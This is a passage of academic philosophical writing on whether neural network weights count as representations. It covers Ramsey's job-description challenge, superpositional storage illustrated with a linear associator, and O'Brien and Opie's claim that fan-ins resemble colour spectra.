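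Ramsey answers worries of this sort with the example of the car, which has nobody inside and steers by using the match between its groove and the track. If the only issue were whether a match needs a mind, Ramsey's side of the exchange would seem to me the better one, because the groove bends where the track bends whether or not anyone can read it as a map.

 The rearranged map shows that a simple match isn't necessary for successful navigation, but not that a match can never explain it.

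Tonneau also thinks that Ramsey's standard is too demanding for his own examples. Ordinary representations such as pictures and maps need someone to use them, and Tonneau concludes that this casts doubt on every concept of inner representation. Weights would then have the same status as stored sentences, but this would not help anyone who thinks that weights represent, because neither would qualify as a representation.

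### Learning and the possibility of error

The obvious objection to the comparison with a rock is that networks are trained. Training adjusts a network's weights because the adjustments reduce its errors, so the weights have a function that a rock's shape lacks. A network can also make mistakes, such as naming Lyon as the capital of France, while a rock that stops halfway down a hill hasn't made one.

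This reply draws on Dretske, whose account Spitzer used to defend tacit representation. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, explains that Ramsey answers Dretske with the example of a firing pin. The pin reliably links the trigger to the shot, and gunsmiths put it there for that reason, but it does not represent the trigger. Ramsey aimed this example at states that respond to inputs, such as active hidden units, so it is only his likely answer about weights, but it applies to them easily. A misfire, like the failure of a damaged heart valve, is a malfunction and not a false statement. Weights therefore differ from rocks in having a function they can fail to perform, but firing pins have one too.

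Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, describes a similar dispute over the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of representation, which also relies on function. Millikan holds that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, because its function is to prepare the body for them. Ramsey objects that this doesn't explain how the adrenaline serves as a representation. Morgan adds that preparing the body for action seems no more representational than filtering the blood.

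The reply from error is stronger if the errors form a pattern. Suppose a model names Lyon as the capital of France, places the French parliament there, and sends a visiting ambassador there. We should expect these mistakes if the model had the capital wrong, and we need that content to say what they have in common, which is not true of a misfire. Ramsey might answer that the model just has several bad dispositions. To rule that out, we would need evidence that those dispositions share a source.

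Sprevak's own objection leads to a similar conclusion. He argues that a state's dependence on something might give it a content, but that its wider role in explaining the system's success makes it a representation. For example, a cell that responds to edges may be part of a model of the scene that guides what an animal does. Sprevak is discussing detectors here. To apply his point to weights, we would have to show that a stored content explains success across a range of tasks, and Ramsey could reasonably ask for that evidence before accepting that weights are representations.

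### Can a network contain a model?

Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez have another argument, which doesn't depend on their attack on maps. They accept Ramsey's standard for the sake of argument and claim that networks meet it. Their main example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 on family relationships. It could give correct answers about relationships missing from its training. They explain this by the arrangement of its hidden activation patterns, which they say matches the family's structure much as the diagram of names and arrows does.

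Ramsey had considered evidence of this kind in the book. Researchers often show that a network's activation patterns fall into clusters that correspond to categories in the world. He replied that clustering reveals how the network represents things only if we already assume that its hidden units are representations. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez answer that the whole set of relations among the patterns matters, not the individual clusters. This is the right thing to look for, but Ramsey's groove does more than match the track, because the car steers by it. To make the cases parallel, they would need to show that the network gets its answers by using the match.

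Ramsey does not deny that this could happen. He acknowledges that Dan Ryder's network theory of the cortex posits inner models, and he treats such theories as exceptions. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez reply that a theory's popularity is little evidence of whether its states represent. They are right, and Ramsey's complaint concerns the reasons given in most connectionist theories for talking of representations, not what a network could contain.

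The discussion so far concerns activations, but Ramsey also doubts that the same weights could represent many distinct contents at once. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez reply that he treats the whole grid of weights as a single vehicle. O'Brien and Opie had suggested dividing it into fan-ins, each consisting of the weights on the connections into one hidden unit. For example, one unit's fan-in might be 2, −1 and 1, while another unit has a different one. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez say that Ramsey's worry disappears because different fan-ins are different physical conditions.

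Dividing the grid into fan-ins probably just moves the worry. If a network uses one unit to answer questions about both France and Japan, we still can't tell which content that unit's fan-in carries. The defender now has smaller vehicles but still lacks a separate one for each fact.

Ramsey commented on a draft of Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez's paper. In a note, they report his saying that he uses the danger of finding representations everywhere to motivate his case against receptors and dispositions, but does not use the opposite danger, of treating all computation as a useful fiction, as direct support for the classical kinds of representation. The note contains no reply to the argument about fan-ins. Ramsey would probably reply that a fan-in, like any other structure, must be shown to function as a stand-in. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez at least avoid the charge that their view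 makes everything a representation, because they require a structural match that the system can exploit, and not every structure with dispositions has one.

### Are classical symbols any more distinct?

Morgan disputes the contrast with classical machines. A computer might store a sentence in fragments scattered across its memory. The fragments wouldn't look like a sentence, and they would count as that sentence only because of how the processor reads them, that is, because of the dispositions they ground in the machine. Morgan argues that if we still call the sentence an explicit representation, we can't dismiss a network's weights just because they are spread out and matter only through the dispositions they support. He thinks Ramsey's argument relies on a misleading picture of explicit representation as something like a word on a printed page.

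Morgan just sketches this in a footnote, and we can only guess how Ramsey would answer. He could say that the processor's dispositions determine *which* symbol the fragments make up, and that the symbol then has a further role, such as standing for a person in a model of a family. On this view, the weights have no such further role and only transform one set of activations into another.

Morgan's point disposes of one version of the premise about distinct rules. If "distinct" means stored in one place, classical symbols need not be distinct either. But "distinct" could instead mean that a machine can use or change one item without using or changing the others. A sentence scattered across a disk can be distinct in this sense, since a program can find and rewrite its fragments without changing any other sentence. It is harder to see how a network's rules could be, because the network uses each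 weight to process many inputs.

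## Can separate contents be told apart when they share the same weights?

To judge Ramsey's doubt that the same weights could represent many distinct contents, we need to know what follows when contents share weights.

### Two kinds of superposition

Connectionists often say that networks have "distributed" representations, but they have meant several things by it. The philosopher Tim van Gelder sorted out these meanings in *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?* (1991), where PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, another name for connectionism. As LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains, one common meaning is only that each item takes up many units. A sentence stored in fragments across a disk is distributed in that sense. Van Gelder proposed a stronger notion, superposition, in which the same resources represent two or more contents. In superpositional storage, those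 resources are weights, so one set of weights stores many contents and each weight contributes to many of them.

Superposition comes in degrees, since two contents may share all their weights or only a few. One set of weights can hold only a limited number of contents. A Hopfield network, for example, can complete stored patterns from fragments, but it can hold fewer than a fifth as many patterns as it has units.

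Elhage and colleagues used "superposition" differently in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), to describe activations. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* defines this kind of superposition as representing more features than the network has neurons, by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. As a crude example, two neurons could represent three features by three directions spaced evenly around a circle. Each feature would disturb the readings for the other two, but this would seldom matter if the features seldom occurred together. Activations exist only while the network processes an input. Superpositional storage is a property of the weights, and a network can have it without superposition in its activations.

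### A matrix that stores two pairs

The linear associator is about the simplest memory with superpositional storage. It stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key, which is the input, and a value, which is the output it should return. To store a pair, we multiply every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a grid of products. We then add up the grids for all the pairs:

W = Σ v kᵀ

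Here k is a key, v is its value, v kᵀ is the grid of products of their entries, and Σ means we add the grids together. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a Hebbian memory, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. To look up a key, we take its dot product with each row of W.

Suppose the key for France is (0.6, 0.8) and its value, which stands for Paris, is (1, 1). The key for Japan is (0.8, −0.6) and its value, for Tokyo, is (1, −1).

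- The grid for France has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8).
- The grid for Japan has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6).
- Their sum, W, has rows (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4).

Looking up France gives (1.4 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 1 from the top row and (−0.2 × 0.6) + (1.4 × 0.8) = 1 from the bottom row, which is exactly the value for Paris. Looking up Japan gives (1.4 × 0.8) − (0.2 × 0.6) = 1 and (−0.2 × 0.8) − (1.4 × 0.6) = −1, which is exactly the value for Tokyo.

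Both pairs share all four weights. The 1.4 in the top row, for example, is 0.6 from France plus 0.8 from Japan, and changing any of the weights would alter both answers. Looking up one country still doesn't mix in the other's value, because the two keys are at right angles, so their dot product is (0.6 × 0.8) − (0.8 × 0.6) = 0. When we look up France, the output is the Paris value times 1 (the dot product of France's key with itself) plus the Tokyo value times 0 (the dot product of the two keys).

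### When the keys overlap

Suppose Japan's key is (1, 0) instead. Its dot product with France's key is 0.6, so the keys overlap. The same recipe gives a matrix with rows (1.6, 0.8) and (−0.4, 0.8), and looking up France returns (1.6, 0.4), which is the Paris value plus 0.6 times the Tokyo value. Garcia and colleagues call the Paris part the signal and the Tokyo part cross-talk, which is also commonly called interference.

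Interference doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A language model has to choose from a fixed vocabulary, so Garcia and colleagues count a fact as stored if the output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other. The output (1.6, 0.4) has a dot product of 2 with Paris and 1.2 with Tokyo. Paris still has the larger dot product, but the gap is 0.8, down from 2 when the keys were at right angles. If we kept adding pairs with overlapping keys, some answers would eventually be wrong.

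Other weights would do better with the same two keys. A matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (−1, 2) returns both values exactly, although the keys still overlap. Adding grids together doesn't produce this matrix, but training that corrects errors can. But when keys have two numbers, a third key must be a mixture of the first two, and the matrix will return the same mixture of their values, whatever we wanted it to return. So sharing weights isn't enough to cause interference, which depends on how the keys are related, how many pairs there are and how the weights are set.

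### Which pairs did the matrix store?

The first matrix, with rows (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4), also responds to keys that we never used. It returns (1.4, −0.2) for the key (1, 0) and (0.2, 1.4) for the key (0, 1). If we had stored those two pairs instead, we would have ended up with the same four numbers. In general, if we choose any two keys of length one that are at right angles and pair each with whatever W returns for it, the recipe gives back W. We therefore can't tell from the matrix alone whether we stored the pairs for France and Japan or one of the infinitely many alternatives.

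The MLP layers of a language model raise the same difficulty. Garcia and colleagues prove that such a layer is exactly equivalent to a more elaborate Hebbian memory, in which each stored example contributes its output according to how similar its input is to the current one. The layer can therefore be described as a memory, but the theorem does not determine which facts it stores. The "stored examples" are just some inputs paired with the outputs that the layer gives for them, and the inputs need only vary enough for a certain matrix to have an inverse. Inputs that never appeared in training could meet this condition as well as any others.

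We could use information about which keys W receives to decide what it stores, but then we could never say that it returned a wrong value. If the rest of the network only ever delivers the keys for France and Japan, it doesn't matter what W would return for (1, 0). Similarly, a disk returns something for every address, and we need an index to know which addresses hold files. But if a matrix stores whatever it returns for the keys it receives, then the matrix that returned (1.6, 0.4) for France returned exactly what it had stored, rather than a distorted value for Paris.

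The training history would restore the possibility of error. Someone set up that matrix to return (1, 1) for France, so (1.6, 0.4) is a poor copy of (1, 1). But two matrices with identical numbers could have different histories. They would then store different contents yet return the same output for every key, so the difference in content would not affect what they do, which is Ramsey's complaint. A defender probably needs both the history, to establish what the network should return for a key, and the inputs, to show that the pair still has some use.

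### The network that learned 16 propositions

Ramsey and colleagues based their case against belief on a small network whose contents share weights. They began with the claim, which they called propositional modularity, that we ordinarily think of beliefs as functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active.

Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are semantically interpretable because each has a content, which we use in generalisations. For example, people who believe that snow will delay the train and learn that it has snowed usually expect the train to be late. Beliefs are causally active because they produce behaviour and further beliefs.

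One belief can also be active while another is idle. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to that conclusion. According to common sense, there is normally a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both.

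Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs coded an animal and the other eight a property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 followed by 00001111. The training set had ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set. The researchers trained a second network in the same way, but added a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs".

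They thought it made no sense to ask whether one particular proposition had helped cause an answer from the first network, because any answer depends on many of the network's weights and each weight helps to encode many propositions. They also argued that although both networks encode "Dogs have fur", the networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could identify and use in a scientific law. In common-sense psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur form a genuine psychological kind. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs.

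They did not claim that human memory works like this. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs could use the same argument to reject the networks as models of memory. The argument also applies only to models whose hidden units don't stand for anything recognisable and whose makers offer them as accounts of thinking itself rather than of the hardware beneath it.

Ramsey and colleagues report many widespread differences between a network trained on 16 propositions and one trained on the same 16 plus "Fish have eggs." The added proposition may not explain these differences, because two networks that learn the *same* 16 propositions will usually also differ if they start from different random weights. A better test would start with the first network and change its weights just enough to add "Fish have eggs" while keeping its other answers.

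The networks also share a feature that can be described. For a single unit, the weight vectors that produce the answer "true" to a given input are those whose dot product with the input exceeds some threshold, and they all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Hidden units complicate the boundary, but there is still a condition that both networks meet. This fits Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), where a network's variables correspond to features finer than the concepts that people consciously use. We would then expect to find a belief in a pattern across many variables and not in any single one. However, the pattern described here amounts to the fact that the weights make the network answer "true", which a critic who thinks that weights hold only dispositions could readily accept.

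### What does sharing rule out?

Ramsey and colleagues' main argument is that the contents can't act separately because they share weights. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this argument is missing a step, since a content with no part of the network to itself may still have a causal role.

Egan compares a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene has no special significance for a biochemist. This is a poor example, because biologists have traced the disease to a single changed letter in one gene, which is about as discrete as a cause can be. A whirlpool would be a better example, because it can sink a boat although no particular body of water belongs to it for long. But Clouseau's case requires more than a cause with no fixed parts. If his belief about the train was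 active and his belief about the hotel was idle, the underlying process must have differed from what it would have been if the hotel belief had been active and the train belief idle.

The linear associator helps here, because it separates three claims that are easy to run together:

| Claim | France and Japan in the first matrix |
|---|---|
| The contents share weights | True of all four weights |
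| Nobody can recover the contents separately | False, given the keys |
| The contents cannot act separately | False: the Tokyo value contributes nothing when we look up France |

Superposition implies that the stored pairs share weights, but not that they can't be told apart or can't act separately. If we know the keys, we can recover each value exactly, and we can delete one pair by subtracting its grid from W. Looking up France uses all four weights, including whatever Japan contributed to them, but Japan's contributions cancel out.

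Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, argue against the same inference. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if some units and connections are active, every representation they encode is active too, and they offer a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

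A critic might reply that nothing in such a network is both causally separate and really distributed. In the associator, we can describe the inputs with new axes, so that France's key becomes (1, 0) and Japan's becomes (0, 1). The matrix then has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with one column for Paris and another for Tokyo. The two contents no longer share weights, and the critic can say that they had separate places all along. When keys overlap, however, no rotation of the axes gives each pair its own column, and simply adding the grids produces cross-talk.

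The objection still fails. If the original axes correspond to the network's actual units, they aren't an arbitrary choice, and each actual connection does serve both pairs. Overlapping keys don't guarantee cross-talk either, since the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (−1, 2) returned both values exactly. The critic has a stronger case when a network has to store more pairs than it can keep apart, but the contents will then still be partly separate.

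A more serious problem with calling the Tokyo pair idle is that we can also treat the first matrix as a memory of the pairs with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). France's key is 0.6 of one of these plus 0.8 of the other, so the output (1, 1) is 0.6 × (1.4, −0.2) plus 0.8 × (0.2, 1.4). On this description, both stored pairs contributed to the answer. Whether a content was active therefore depends on which contents we think the matrix stores, and we need the network's inputs or its history to decide that. The associator shows that contents with shared weights can act separately, but only if we already have a reason to divide them one way rather than another.

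### Looking for separate contents in trained networks

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their network might encode propositions separately in some way nobody had noticed, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that this was likely, which was reasonable in 1990. Researchers can now investigate the question in much larger networks, including language models, by measuring which weights matter to which facts.

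Older work suggests that there is no single answer for all networks. In *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, Dennett (1989) describes hidden units that are always on when the subject is dogs. If someone disables a unit that seems to be the network's symbol for dogs, the network still tells dogs from cats almost as well as before, because units with no apparent meaning help make the distinction. If those other units are disabled and the apparent symbols are kept, the network fails. A unit that is active for a content therefore need not be where the network stores that content.

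Medler, Dawson and Kingstone found more separation in a network they trained on a logic problem. According to LibreTexts, they worked out how specialised each of its 16 hidden units was and then removed the units one at a time. Removing a more specialised unit caused more severe and more specific damage. Their result concerns units, not individual weights, but it shows that training doesn't always spread everything evenly through a network.

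### Clouseau's two beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues considered two other places where a network might keep separate beliefs, one of which is its activations. When the first network processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, a pattern that could serve as the belief. But that pattern disappears with the next input, whereas a belief can last for years.

The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something more durable, the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such a disposition lasts but denied that it could be active in one episode and idle in another. They could not make sense of the claim that, when the network responds to one proposition, its disposition to respond to another had played a part.

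Their network was poorly suited to finding such a role because it receives a coded sentence and produces a verdict in a single pass. Unlike Clouseau, it never draws one conclusion from another, so a stored proposition could not serve as a premise. If a network worked in several steps, we could ask whether it had retrieved the fact about the hotel or the fact about the train before reaching its conclusion. The question about Clouseau might then have an answer even if both facts were stored in the same weights.

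The philosopher Andy Clark tried to answer the question without looking inside the network. As Stich describes the proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without the belief. Suppose you see a car crash and dial 999. You would not have called if you hadn't believed there had been a crash, but you would still have called if you hadn't believed that cats have fur. So of these two beliefs, only the one about the crash was a cause of the call.

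Stich objects that Clark's test fails when a person has more than one sufficient reason for a conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from the train and never thought about the hotel. If he hadn't known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. His belief about the train would then not count as a cause under the test, although by hypothesis it was one.

This is a good objection to Clark's test, but it doesn't show that the beliefs had no separate roles. The same objection would apply to a classical program that kept the two facts in separate files and consulted only one. There, we would check which file the program had opened, not what it would have done with one file missing. For a network, we would need a similar record of what it retrieved on that occasion. We can get a simple version of this for the associator by calculating how much each stored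 pair contributes to an actual output.

### Do beliefs need separate parts?

In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Stich explains that Clark had come to deny that common sense is committed to beliefs being straightforward causes. On this view, to say that people grasp a concept is to credit them with an overall skill, which may depend on many unrelated mechanisms. No discovery about how a network stores information could then show that it lacked beliefs.

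This makes it rather easy to count as a believer. A robot that looked up every response in an enormous table might behave exactly like a believer, and so might a body that Martians controlled remotely. To exclude such cases, Clark added that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concept. Stich replied that his cat probably couldn't make such a judgment, though many people would say that it has beliefs. He also thought that philosophers, himself included, had been too ready to say what ordinary people think about belief without researching the question.

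Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, questions whether common sense contains a theory of belief. He compares our everyday understanding of other people to our understanding of how liquids behave. Both are crafts that we use quickly and usually successfully. People who are good at a craft may still have false theories about it. If propositional modularity is only a theory about the craft, we could correctly say that Henry believes his keys are in the refrigerator even if the theory were false. But this doesn't tell us whether Henry's belief has its own vehicle, which is what a defender of stored contents wants to know.

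Stich himself came to doubt that "there are no beliefs" follows from "common sense is wrong about beliefs". Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, which were real, while chemists once thought that burning things gave off phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich says he no longer thinks there is a correct theory of reference that decides which of these cases a seriously mistaken theory resembles. He suspects that the claim that there are no beliefs is neither true nor false.

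In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues said that the network had stored information about whether the propositions were true, and that we could plausibly view networks of this kind as encoding a set of propositions collectively. They denied only that the network encoded them one by one, and they did not conclude that it held only dispositions. Someone who thinks that weights represent nothing therefore needs a further argument, such as the one Ramsey gave later.

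## Do weights represent by resembling what a network has learned about?

Ramsey argued that nothing about how a neural network works requires us to view its weights as representations. O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, quote this argument and try to answer it. They claim that a trained network's weights resemble what the network has learned about, and that the network gets the right answers because of this resemblance.

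The proposed resemblance is structural. The mercury in a thermometer represents temperature by its length. A longer column goes with a higher temperature, so the relations among the lengths match the relations among the temperatures, even though length is nothing like heat. For a network, the claim is that relations among the weights match relations among the things the network deals with.

### Why activations are not enough

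O'Brien and Opie define computation as a causal process whose course depends on the contents of the representations in it. Without a condition like this, they think, digestion would count as computation too. A digital computer meets the condition because people choose its rules so that its operations on symbols fit what the symbols mean. An analog computer meets it through the structure of its representations. For example, we can find how far a particle travelled by plotting its velocity against time and measuring the area under the curve.

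O'Brien and Opie's test case is a network that Laakso and Cottrell designed to sort colours. Its inputs are 523 reflectance spectra, each recording how much light a coloured card reflects at 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. The network has one input unit for each wavelength, three hidden units, and five output units, for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. After training, it classified more than 90 per cent of the spectra correctly. O'Brien and Opie trained networks of the same kind and found that the hidden activation patterns for each colour fell into their own region. They accept that these patterns represent colours.

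However, a hidden pattern exists only once the weights have acted on the input. O'Brien and Opie call such patterns "the products, not the source, of processing". If only activations have content, the hidden pattern's content cannot explain how the network produced that pattern from the spectrum.

This is right about the hidden pattern, but the input pattern also has content and helps to cause the hidden one. So the argument concerns what the network itself contributes. It doesn't show that the weights have content, because someone could accept it and conclude that the step from input to hidden units isn't computation in O'Brien and Opie's sense, which is close to what Ramsey recommended. O'Brien and Opie need separate evidence that the weights represent something.

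### Curves in the weights

They first checked whether networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights. They trained 20 networks to nearly perfect accuracy on the colour task and compared the first-layer weights of all 190 pairs. The correlations varied randomly around zero.

Networks can evidently sort the same colours with quite different weights. If the networks had all learned the same three sets of weights and only assigned them to different hidden units, about 32 of the 190 pairs would have had the same order by chance, because three units have only six possible orders. Those pairs would have correlated strongly, but the actual correlations fitted a normal distribution centred on zero.

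O'Brien and Opie therefore looked for a pattern within each fan-in, the weights into one hidden unit. Each fan-in has 61 weights, one per wavelength, so we can draw it as a curve and compare it with a spectrum. They used an easier task, with about 25 spectra each for red, green and blue, and a network with three hidden units. In the network they present as typical, each fan-in had much the same shape as the average spectrum of a different colour. Its weights were relatively high at wavelengths where cards of that colour reflect a lot of light, and relatively low where they reflect little. They judged the similarity by eye.

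O'Brien and Opie's case that the resemblance has causal effects relies on the dot product. Suppose there are only three wavelengths: short, medium and long. A red card reflects 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and a blue card reflects 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. A fan-in with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has roughly the shape of the red spectrum. Its dot product with the red card is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.77, and with the blue card it is 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.23. If we swap the first and last weights, the red card gets 0.21 and the blue card 0.79. The numbers in the fan-in are the same, so its response to red must depend on how they are arranged. O'Brien and Opie describe a fan-in as a filter for inputs of a certain shape, and they conclude that the content of the weights drives the processing.

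This gives a good answer to Ramsey's complaint that no single weight carries a rule. Simms (2004) discusses an early version of the proposal in the thesis *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, and replies that maps work as wholes, so we shouldn't expect to find a separate command in each part. In the same way, a curve can have the shape of a red spectrum although no point on it does.

### Is the resemblance used?

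Structural resemblance alone is little evidence of representation, because almost anything structurally resembles something. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) gives the example of a frog whose patterns of brain activity happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, though nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, Shea (2014) argues that a match can help to fix content only if the system can and does use it.

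The colour network also calls for caution because training changes each weight in proportion to the activation on its connection. The weights into a first-layer unit therefore end up as roughly their starting values plus a weighted sum of the training inputs. We should expect them to look something like a mixture of spectra whether or not the resemblance is useful, so we need separate evidence that it is.

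Williams asks whether the system's processing responds to the structure, and whether the system's success depends on how well the structure matches what it is supposed to represent. The fan-ins in the three-colour network do well on both questions. Rearranging a unit's weights changes its response, and in the small example it made the unit respond to the wrong colour.

These conditions may still be too easy to meet. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when it receives the ultrasound of a hunting bat. The cell's two states match the presence and absence of ultrasound, and the cricket escapes because they match. A loose definition would count this simple detector as a structural representation, so Artiga considers a stricter one, on which the system must use the relations *between* its vehicles. A traveller going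 from Paris to Berlin uses the distance between two dots on a map, but the cricket does not use the relation between "on" and "off".

It is hard to say whether a fan-in passes this stricter test. All 61 weights affect the hidden unit's response, and their relative sizes matter. But the unit adds everything up into one number, and the rest of the network couldn't recover from that number the fact that red cards reflect more light at 650 nanometres than at 450. The network can use the shape of the curve only to sort cards, which is less than a traveller does with a map.

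In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin argues that some detectors satisfy even the most demanding account of structural representation. Since Ramsey regards detectors as mere causal relays, Facchin concludes that structural representations are relays as well. If so, O'Brien and Opie have explained how a colour detector comes to be tuned to red, and Ramsey could accept their whole explanation while still regarding the detector as a relay.

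Antibodies illustrate this objection. After a viral infection, the body has antibodies whose shape fits part of the virus. The fit comes from past exposure, outlasts the infection, and explains why the antibody binds. Antibodies can also make something like a mistake, such as binding to harmless pollen. Yet immunologists would gain little by saying that antibodies represent viruses.

The philosopher John Haugeland, in a passage that Simms quotes, similarly questioned whether know-how in a network's weights is any more representational than a reflex or an allergy. He then suggested in its defence that whatever lets us recognise a friend's face might represent something constant about it that no single glimpse reveals. The average red spectrum is similar, since no individual card need have it. But an antibody that fits several strains of a virus shares this feature, so that feature can't be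 what makes a fan-in a representation. Anyone willing to say that antibodies represent viruses can accept O'Brien and Opie's conclusion, but others will want the network to do more with its weights than match inputs to them.

### Content that a system cannot use yet

Requiring that a system use the content of its representations would rule out content the system cannot currently exploit. Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006), in *Representation and unexploited content*, argue that representations can have such content and that an adequate theory must allow for it. For example, someone who has learned only to look up towns on a map could later learn to measure distances on it, and it is natural to say that the map showed the distances all along.

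Neural networks may contain something similar. In *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) trained a range of networks on colour tasks. The networks only had to name the right category, but Townsend found that their hidden activations also reflected how similar the colours were to one another. Townsend regards this similarity structure as unexploited content.

But if resemblance gives weights content whether or not anything uses it, the problem of the frog and the asteroids returns. Unused content also can't meet Ramsey's job-description challenge. A compromise is to say that a structure counts as a representation only if the system uses some of its match with the world, but that it can then represent more than the system has used so far. On that view, the map represents distances because people already use it to find towns, while the asteroids still don't count as a representation.

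### Networks of other sizes

O'Brien and Opie's three-colour network had one hidden unit for each colour. Townsend, whose thesis they supervised, repeated the comparison with all five colours and different numbers of hidden units. With five hidden units, only some fan-ins resembled an average spectrum. With two, three, four or 25 units, there was no clear resemblance, and some of the curves were quite erratic.

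The small example suggests why extra colours make a difference. Suppose a yellow card reflects 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. The fan-in shaped like the red spectrum gives it 0.01 + 0.14 + 0.72 = 0.87, which is more than the red card's 0.77. A fan-in of 0, −1 and 0 separates the two cards better, with −0.2 for red and −0.7 for yellow, but it resembles neither spectrum. It responds only to the one wavelength at which the cards differ much. Training rewards a network for telling colours apart, and weights that resemble each colour's spectrum aren't always the best for doing so.

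The average spectra may instead be spread across several fan-ins, as Townsend suggests. The memory that stored the capitals of France and Japan under keys at right angles works this way. Each row of its matrix is a fan-in. The first row is the sum of the two keys, and the second is France's key minus Japan's. Neither row matches either key, but half the sum of the rows is exactly France's key. A defender could therefore say that the fan-ins resemble the inputs *collectively*. This claim is weaker, because combining the fan-ins freely can also produce many curves that have nothing to do with the task. We would need some reason, such as what the next layer does with the fan-ins, to prefer one combination to another.

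The resemblance O'Brien and Opie found is probably real for their network, but it can't explain how networks in general sort colours.

### What could resemble the capital of France?

Even a perfect template for red is not a belief about red. A template can be wrong in one sense, for instance if it peaks at a wavelength that red cards hardly reflect, but it doesn't represent anything as being the case. The fact that Paris is the capital of France involves two things and a particular relation between them, and a model that has learned this fact must distinguish it from the fact that Paris is the largest city in France.

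A single fact of this kind has almost no structure for a model to resemble, because any two related items have the same structure as France and its capital. To find a meaningful match, we have to consider many facts at once and look for a relation inside the model that holds between each country and its own capital but not between other pairs.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), whose experiment Williams discusses, found something like this in the activations of language models. They extracted a vector that the model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed other prompts tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and often only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers.

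Suppose a model places France, Poland and China at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and their capitals at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1). Adding (0, 1) takes each country to its capital. The added vector is the same for every country, so it can't contain the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital. The model gets that answer right because of where it places Warsaw. If Warsaw and Beijing were swapped, the same addition would give wrong answers for Poland and China. The arrangement as a whole resembles the pairing of countries with capitals, and the model uses that resemblance to answer.

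A defender of representation in weights would have to show that the weights have such an arrangement. This is possible in principle, since trained weights fix the vector a language model uses to score each word it might produce. But Merullo and colleagues intervened on activations, so their result shows at most that the weights *produce* a useful structure, and O'Brien and Opie's complaint about hidden patterns applies to it. Researchers who treat MLP layers as memories describe the weights into a hidden unit as a key that certain inputs match, much like a fan-in filter. But inside a language model those inputs are other activations, so matching them doesn't yet show that the weights match anything in France.

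It is also unclear whether the structure would concern cities and countries at all. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that for a while most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" has the capital wrong but has correctly predicted what people write. A model's initial training rewards predicting text, which suggests that the structure is useful because it matches patterns of words. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* defends this view of the activations of models with only that training, and argues that later fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. For most capitals, the facts and the word patterns agree, so finding a resemblance wouldn't tell us which of them the model represents.

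A defender of the view that weights encode knowledge may not need resemblance. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is a clear case of representation when stored in a database, even though its structure is nothing like that of France. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests that language models combine structural representations with purely nominal ones, whose structure has no meaningful relation to their content. If models store capitals nominally, failing to find a resemblance in the weights would not show that the weights hold only dispositions.

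## Can a disposition have enough inner structure to count as tacit knowledge?

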